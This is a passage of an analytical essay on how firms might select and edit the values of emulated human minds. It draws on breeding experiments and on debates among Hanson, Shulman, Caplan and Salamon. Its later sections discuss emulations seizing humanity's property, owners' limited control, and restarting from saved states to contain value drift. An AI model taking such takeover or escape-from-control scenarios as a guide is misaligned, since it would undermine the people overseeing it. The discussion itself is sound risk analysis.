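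Mouse behaviour is a closer and more discouraging comparison. *Genetic background limits generalizability of genotype-phenotype relationships* (Sittig, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2016) examined whether mutations have the same effects in different strains of mice. According to BioWorld, a mutation could increase anxious behaviour in some strains and reduce it in others. Abraham Palmer, the senior author, told BioWorld that the rest of an animal's genes filter the effect of any mutation.

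The Transmitter's *CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits* reports that a mutation linked to autism had very different effects on body and behaviour across the 33 strains. In *A behavioral test battery for mouse models of Angelman syndrome*, one mutation changed swimming test results in opposite directions in a pure strain and in a cross between that strain and another, but it had similar effects in both kinds of mice on three other tests.

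Edits to values may therefore be personal more often than edits to speed or stamina. Shulman noted that the more personal the edits, the greater the advantage a lineage gains by accumulating them, since competitors can't simply copy its discoveries. A firm would then have good reason to keep experimenting on the template it knows best, and less reason to scan anyone new.

### Who agrees to be edited

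Hanson suggested in the Overcoming Bias post that an emulation could accept the terms of a copy's life, including when that life will end, before being copied. The copy would then wake up remembering that it had agreed.

This is less convincing for crude edits, because nobody can predict what an untested edit will do. The template can accept a risk, but it can't know whether the result will be mild boredom or terror. The edited copy's opinion doesn't help much either. If the edit made it more agreeable, it will probably say it is happy with the edit, as it would with almost anything.

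Firms can also select for willingness to be edited. In 1994, Hanson expected that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Shulman added that even someone who cares only about her own future copies would want to change them so that they cared about one another. So templates that consent to experiments may be easy to find, and their consent would be weak evidence of how most people would feel about being edited.

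Some owners would experiment on emulated minds without asking them. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working, and that the torture would leave no physical evidence. A government that banned cruel experiments would have trouble detecting them.

### The failed copies

One round of the cycle, with 78 copies for each of 1,000 edits, would use 78,000 copies. If each ran for a subjective week, they would live for about 1,500 subjective years in total. If emulations can suffer and a third of the edits caused serious distress, the firm's attempt to make its clerks slightly more patient would have produced up to 500 years of distress.

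A firm that tests edits could prevent much of the suffering involved by testing in stages. It would run one copy with each edit for an hour, drop the edits that obviously caused distress or confusion, and fully test only the rest. This would also save money, so even a callous firm would have a reason to do it.

Stopping trials early doesn't help with damage that appears late. To learn that an edit causes despair after a year, a firm has to run copies until they despair. If it kept every trial short to spare its test copies, the despair would first appear among its workers. Deleting the damaged copies would end their distress, though on some views of personal identity it would also kill them. The firm could store them instead, in case someone later learned how to repair them, but it would have little financial reason to do so.

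### Loyalty and mental agility

Hanson had another objection to Shulman's plan for highly loyal emulations. In the Overcoming Bias post, he argued that genes and culture have been adapting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time and that we already seem well suited to them, so pushing minds further in that direction would probably weaken other abilities, such as mental agility.

This resembles the argument that natural selection would already have found any simple improvement, and it has the same weakness. Evolution may have limited loyalty for reasons unrelated to agility, since none of our ancestors belonged to a team of a thousand exact copies. Extra loyalty may therefore reduce agility less than Hanson suggested, at least in principle.

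In practice, crude edits could still make his prediction come true. An edit that stops a clerk from questioning its manager may also stop it from questioning a suspicious invoice. The firm could check by measuring loyalty and agility in every edited group. With about 194 edits, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2. But agility matters most in situations nobody has prepared for, so a firm that tests its clerks only on familiar invoices could miss a large loss of agility.

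Hanson also doubted that so much loyalty would be worth producing. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would cheaply achieve most of the cooperation Shulman wanted. Emulations would need to accept their contracts peacefully, but this would take much less selection than making them devoted to a group. If he is right, employers may never want the most drastic loyalty edits, even if they could make them safely.

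## How fast edits could change values

Even if employers never want drastic loyalty edits, some would want clerks who are more patient, or less afraid of deletion, than the people available for scanning. How long it would take to produce such clerks depends on how far one round of selection moves the template and how soon further rounds stop helping. Animal breeders have an equation for the change from a single round, and geneticists have tracked selected animals and plants over many rounds.

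### The breeder's equation

The firm that refilled its office from an unedited template every Monday made no progress, because none of the differences between its clerks were heritable. Breeders write the same rule as

R = h² × S

where S, the *selection differential*, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and the *response*, R, is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose a farmer breeds from sheep whose fleeces weigh 1 kg more than the flock's average. If the heritability of fleece weight is 0.3, their lambs will grow fleeces about 300 g heavier than average. The other 700 g came from good grazing, luck and combinations of genes that breeding breaks up.

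S depends on how much the candidates vary and how choosy the farmer is. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

An edit has a heritability close to one because copies inherit the whole change and no second parent dilutes it. Until edits create some differences among emulations, the response to selection (R) is zero.

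The firm also has to measure the edits well. Suppose their effects on patience have a standard deviation of 0.3, where 1 is the standard deviation among people, and a week's luck adds a variance of 0.2 to each copy's score. If the firm tests each edit on one copy, the scores have a variance of 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29, of which only 0.09/0.29, or 31%, is heritable. Testing each edit on 78 copies and averaging the scores cuts the variance from luck to 0.0026 and raises the heritability to 97%. If the firm then picks the edit with the best score out of 200, the true gain in patience is on average 0.46 with one copy per edit, though the score shows 1.48, and 0.81 with 78 copies, where the score shows 0.84.

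### Flies that began nearly identical

Nobody has selected among edited brains. The closest biological case is a population whose members start out almost identical, so breeders have to wait for mutation to produce differences they can select. In *Polygenic mutation in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mackay, Fry and colleagues (1994) began with a strain of fruit flies so inbred that they had nearly the same genes, rather like copies of a template. They bred some lines for many bristles and others for few. After 125 generations, the high and low lines differed by an average of 12.0 bristles on the abdomen and 8.2 on the sternopleural plate, on the side of the thorax.

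New mutations supplied these differences. From the first 25 generations, the team estimated that the *mutational variance*, the variance that new mutations add to a trait in each generation, was about 0.004 times the variance due to the environment. At that rate, if no mutations were lost, inherited differences would take about 250 generations to become as large as those due to food, temperature and chance.

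That figure is fairly typical. *The rate of polygenic mutation*, a survey of flies, beetles, mice and crops, gives a range from about 0.0001 to 0.05. Each human baby has about 70 new mutations, according to *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, but the variation they add barely changes heritability in any one generation. A mutational variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06, so one round of viable edits with a spread of 0.3 would produce a range of differences roughly five times as wide.

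In theory, the flies should have changed faster and faster, because mutation adds variance in every generation and the response depends on how much variance has built up. *Response to selection from new mutation and effective size* explains that the total response should therefore grow roughly with the square of time, so that doubling the time would quadruple the change. Over the long run, however, the response of Mackay's flies slowed, and at times the lines moved against the direction of selection. When the team reversed the selection, the flies changed back quickly. Mackay and colleagues concluded that new mutations affecting bristles tend to harm fitness, so the flies that the experimenters selected probably left fewer young.

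*Spontaneous mutation for a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster* (López and López-Fanjul, 1993) reports on 40 lines that also began without genetic variation, 25 of which carried at least one new mutation affecting abdominal bristles. Mutations with large effects on a trait tend to do more harm elsewhere in the body, and some kill any fly that inherits two copies. A line can still carry such a mutation, because flies with a single copy also have a working version of the gene. An emulation has no second version, so an equally drastic edit would fail. The edits that change values most may therefore be the least likely to be viable.

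### Foxes and maize

Selection works much faster when the population already varies. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia for calm behaviour towards people. Within about six generations, some pups sought human company and wagged their tails at their keepers. Mutation can't have contributed much in so short a time. The foxes came from fur farms and already differed in how much they feared people, and Belyaev's selection built on those differences. Selecting for calmness is also a closer comparison than selecting for bristles, because calmness is a disposition.

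*Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) cites experiments in which genetically varied fly populations gained 13 to 19 standard deviations in abdominal bristle number over 75 to 90 generations, or about 0.2 per generation. If the standard deviation is about two bristles, which is plausible for laboratory flies, Mackay's inbred lines moved about three standard deviations in each direction in 125 generations, roughly an eighth as fast. Maize breeders changed oil yield and other traits by 8 to 27 standard deviations in 70 generations.

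Such experiments typically discarded 80% to 95% of each generation and then restored the population to its original size, much as an owner of emulations might. But the flies and maize reproduced sexually, which kept creating new combinations of their genes, so the original differences kept producing improvements for dozens of generations. Emulations don't breed, so an owner who scans 10,000 people and keeps the most patient one gets all the improvement available from their differences in a single step.

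Another advantage of the existing differences among living people is that natural selection has already filtered them. Huang, Lyman and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation*, found that new mutations in flies had much larger effects than the genetic differences common in wild populations. They inferred that natural selection removes variants that push traits too far from the usual values. A new edit would not have been filtered this way, and nobody would know what else it does until someone tested it.

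### A worked example

To compare edits with a choice among people, we can put numbers on the firm's search for a more patient clerk. Nobody has measured any of these inputs in an emulation, so they are all assumptions:

- The firm tries 10,000 edits and 2% are viable, which leaves 200.
- The effects of viable edits on patience average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.
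- The firm's tests correctly identify the best edit.
- Each round of editing yields 70% as much as the round before.

The best of 200 edits is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average edit, so the first round gains 2.75 × 0.3, or about 0.8. Each later round gains 70% as much as the one before, so the next three gain 0.58, 0.40 and 0.28. The total is 2.3 after five rounds and can never exceed 0.82/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.7. An average person moved by 2.7 would be more patient than all but about one person in 300.

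If the firm instead scanned 10,000 people and picked the most patient, it would get someone 3.9 standard deviations above average without any edits. Selecting people works better in this example because patience has a standard deviation of 1 among people but only 0.3 among edits, and because nearly all of the people can function, whereas 98% of the edits fail. Copies of a scanned person also inherit all of that person's patience, whether it came from genes, parents or a long apprenticeship.

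Choosing whom to scan yields less patience if the firm needs other qualities too. Suppose it will scan only people in the top 1% at bookkeeping, and bookkeeping skill is unrelated to patience. That leaves 100 of its 10,000 candidates, and the most patient of them would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the firm requires the top 0.1%, it has ten candidates, and the most patient would be about 1.5 above average. Hanson suggested in 1994 that if scanning were very expensive, copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs. The most patient of 36 people would be about 2.1 above average, which is less than the edits could eventually add.

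The firm could also edit its most patient recruit. If the edits worked as well in that recruit as in an average person, the total would be 3.9 + 2.7, or 6.6 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 50 billion would be that patient. However, the microbes that started out fittest gained least from transferred mutations, so the edits would probably add less than 2.7 to someone already so patient.

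### Which inputs matter most

The eventual total in the example is

total = i × σₑ ÷ (1 − k)

where i is how far the best edit stands above the average edit in standard deviations, σₑ is the spread of the edits' effects, and k is the size of each round's gain relative to the last. This table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | First gain | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 2.7 |
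| Ten times as many edits | 1.03 | 3.4 |
| A tenth as many viable edits | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| Spread of effects halved to 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| Spread of effects doubled to 0.6 | 1.65 | 5.5 |
| Each round yields 50% of the last | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Each round yields 85% of the last | 0.82 | 5.5 |

The spread of effects and the rate at which gains shrink matter most. The firm could double the total gain by finding edits with twice the effect, or by halving the loss from each round to the next. Trying ten times as many edits would raise it by only a quarter. As long as the firm can afford to test many edits and a few hundred survive, the share of viable edits also has a small effect, because a lower share is like trying fewer edits.

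The two most important inputs are very hard to estimate. The drug and lesion studies suggest effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but journals are more likely to publish large effects, so an average edit would probably have a smaller one. The experiments on combined mutations suggest that gains would shrink, but they give no particular reason to choose 70%.

The effects may not follow a bell curve either. Mackay and colleagues saw bursts of change followed by long periods without any, which suggested to them that most mutations have little effect and a few have a large one. Suppose the edits' effects still have a standard deviation of 0.3 but follow a double exponential distribution, which has more extreme values than a bell curve. The best of 200 edits then gains 1.1, and the best of 2,000 gains 1.6. Searching more widely helps more than it would with a bell curve, but testing ten times as many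 edits still doesn't double the gain.

Selection may also work better in one direction than the other. In Mackay's lines, selection reduced the number of abdominal bristles more than it increased it, while the reverse was true of sternopleural bristles. Similarly, crude edits may make clerks impatient much more easily than patient. The average effect would then be below zero, and every total in the table would be too high.

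### Why faster computers stop helping

In his 2016 book, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a subjective week takes ten minutes, so a firm with enough hardware to test every edit at once could finish ten week-long rounds in under two hours. In the worked example, ten rounds produce 97% of the eventual gain in patience. A computer ten times as fast would shorten the time but not increase the total gain.

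Extra hardware could let the firm try more edits per round instead. But even a hundred times as many edits would raise the eventual total only from 2.7 to 4.0, because they would all be of the kinds the firm already had. To go much further, it would need new kinds of edit, such as one that changes a single type of synapse it previously couldn't tell apart from the others.

If each new kind of edit eventually added another 2.7 to patience, and researchers found one every five years, patience would rise by about 0.5 a year on average. That would be true whether each round took ten minutes or a month, because the pace would depend on how often researchers found new kinds of edit.

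Wild species seem to face a similar limit. Pagel and colleagues simulated about 120,000 populations whose environment kept changing in one direction. Only about 5% kept up indefinitely, and new mutations added about twice as much variance per generation in these populations as in the rest. Even these could change by only about 3% of a standard deviation per generation, and the team estimates that typical wild species can sustain at most 2% to 4%.

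The argument that the toolkit sets the pace depends on how the gains shrink. If the second round gained half as much as the first, the third a third as much and so on, the total would grow without limit. It would pass 2.7 after about 16 rounds, 5.5 after about 450 and 8.2 after about 12,000. At ten minutes a round, 450 rounds would take three days and 12,000 would take about 12 weeks. Computing power would then matter a great deal, even with an unchanged toolkit. Parameter noise might behave this way, because a computer can always draw new random numbers.

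But a firm could run that many rounds only if its tests detected very small losses of skill, because small losses add up. To keep 90% of the clerk's ability over 450 rounds, the firm would have to hold the average loss to about 0.02% per round. So either the gains run out or the firm needs much better tests than it needs for a single round.

### Emulated researchers

In a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Shulman challenged the idea that research would remain slow. He wrote that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the limiting resource is "simply computing hardware on which to run emulations". He was discussing how to make emulations cheaper and more capable, not how to change their values, but emulated neuroscientists could also look for new kinds of edit.

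Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the number of researcher-years spent so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

If the researchers' efficiency, e, stays the same, their knowledge, s, grows linearly. If they use what they learn to need less computing power, so that e rises in proportion to s, their knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often.

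The number of kinds of edits may not grow as fast as research does, though. Suppose each new kind of edit takes ten times as much research as the last. If knowledge doubles every month, it grows tenfold in about 3.3 months, so exponential growth in research yields new kinds of edits at a steady rate of one every 3.3 months. That is still much faster than one every five years, and more hardware would make it faster.

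In the same debate, Hanson expected researchers to find the easy improvements first and said it would take time to learn to modify human nature substantially. Yudkowsky thought this conflicted with Hanson's prediction that developers would soon make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper to run. He argued that any technology able to do that without driving emulations insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that he meant savings relative to a first emulation that would probably simulate far too much detail.

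Hanson's reply seems right as far as it goes. A developer who leaves out unnecessary detail only has to check that the emulation behaves as before, which takes little understanding of how it thinks. Changing its values means making it behave differently in some ways but not others, which is harder to get right by trial and error.

Tom West made a related objection in a comment on an Econlib review of Hanson's book. He doubted that anyone could emulate a brain without learning how its components work, since researchers would have an unlimited number of minds to experiment on. He thought they could remove an emulation's self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that one could cut out and leave the rest working. That is true today, but West was talking about what researchers would discover after years of such experiments.

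If West is right, the set of available edits could grow very quickly, but most of the new edits would not be crude. Owners would choose them because they understood the circuits. So fast research would probably shorten the period in which crude edits matter.

### Whether employers would need edits

In 1994 Hanson suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough for employers' needs. The worked example partly supports this, since choosing among 10,000 people beat ten rounds of editing. His view holds up less well where nearly everyone's values would have to change. Copying adults would make raising children a poor investment, and Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. But some people want no children, so a firm could scan one of them.

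In the *Variations* chapter of his 2016 book, Hanson also expected the supply of useful tweaks to grow only slowly after an early burst. He expected new tweaks to help the leading *clans*, his word for all the copies of one person, take a slowly growing share of jobs. If so, edits would mostly reinforce the market's existing choice among people.

In his Econlib review, the economist Bryan Caplan criticised Hanson for making emulations too much like ordinary humans. Hanson predicts their habits from how humans typically behave, yet says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. He concluded that emulations selected so heavily for docility would pose no serious threat to mankind.

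Caplan's objection is about whom employers would scan, so it doesn't depend on edits. It even supports Hanson's view that ordinary variety is enough. If very docile and capable people already exist, the first step towards a docile workforce could take only as long as finding and scanning them.

But employers wouldn't select for docility alone. Hanson expects the most copied people to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. People that exceptional are not usually known for being docile. If docility and drive rarely occur together, employers would have to compromise or turn to edits. In a comment on the review, Hanson also said that controlling emulations isn't always easy, and compared their owners to the shareholders of large firms, who often have little real control over those firms.

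The pace of emulated life also makes docility more important. Caplan assumed that about 100 generations of emulations pass in each human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the yearly chance would be about 40%. Selection for docility would have to reduce that 0.5% to about 0.01% to bring the yearly chance down to 1%.

### What competition would do

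A template may change slowly, but an edited version can replace it almost at once. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 10% takes thousands of years to spread through a human population, whereas a firm that deletes its emulated clerks every evening can replace them all with copies of the new template the next morning.

Competition could force firms to adopt edits that change emulations' values. Shulman expects owners to keep making copies until an emulation earns only enough to pay for its own hardware. Suppose each emulated clerk earns $100 a day and runs on hardware that costs $100 a day. If one firm finds an edit that raises its clerks' earnings to $103, it can make more copies and bid the price of hardware up to $103. The unedited clerks still earn $100 and can no longer pay for their hardware. Other firms must then adopt the edit, find a better one or close, even if the edit also makes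 clerks less honest.

Shulman warned that after enough such changes, earlier generations of humans and emulations might see nothing of value in the resulting population. He thought emulations could avoid this by agreeing on limits and enforcing them with inspectors who regularly restart from saved states. He also recommended choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since they might later set those limits.

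Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. Her main reason was that emulated researchers could design other kinds of artificial intelligence faster than humans could. She added that a brain looks like "spaghetti code", but researchers can try variations, as evolution does, and immediately copy any that work. She thought brains could quickly become inhuman once someone started editing them. But she pointed out that restarting from saved copies could keep values from changing.

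Hanson's slow growth in tweaks and Salamon's fast editing may differ less than they seem to, because they could be measuring time differently. If emulated researchers ran at 1,000 times human speed and found one new kind of edit every 50 subjective years, they would find one about every 18 calendar days. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, and two years would be enough to find about 40 new kinds of edit. The emulations would live through 2,000 years of gradual change, while a human who worked with the same emulation throughout might find it unrecognisable after two years.
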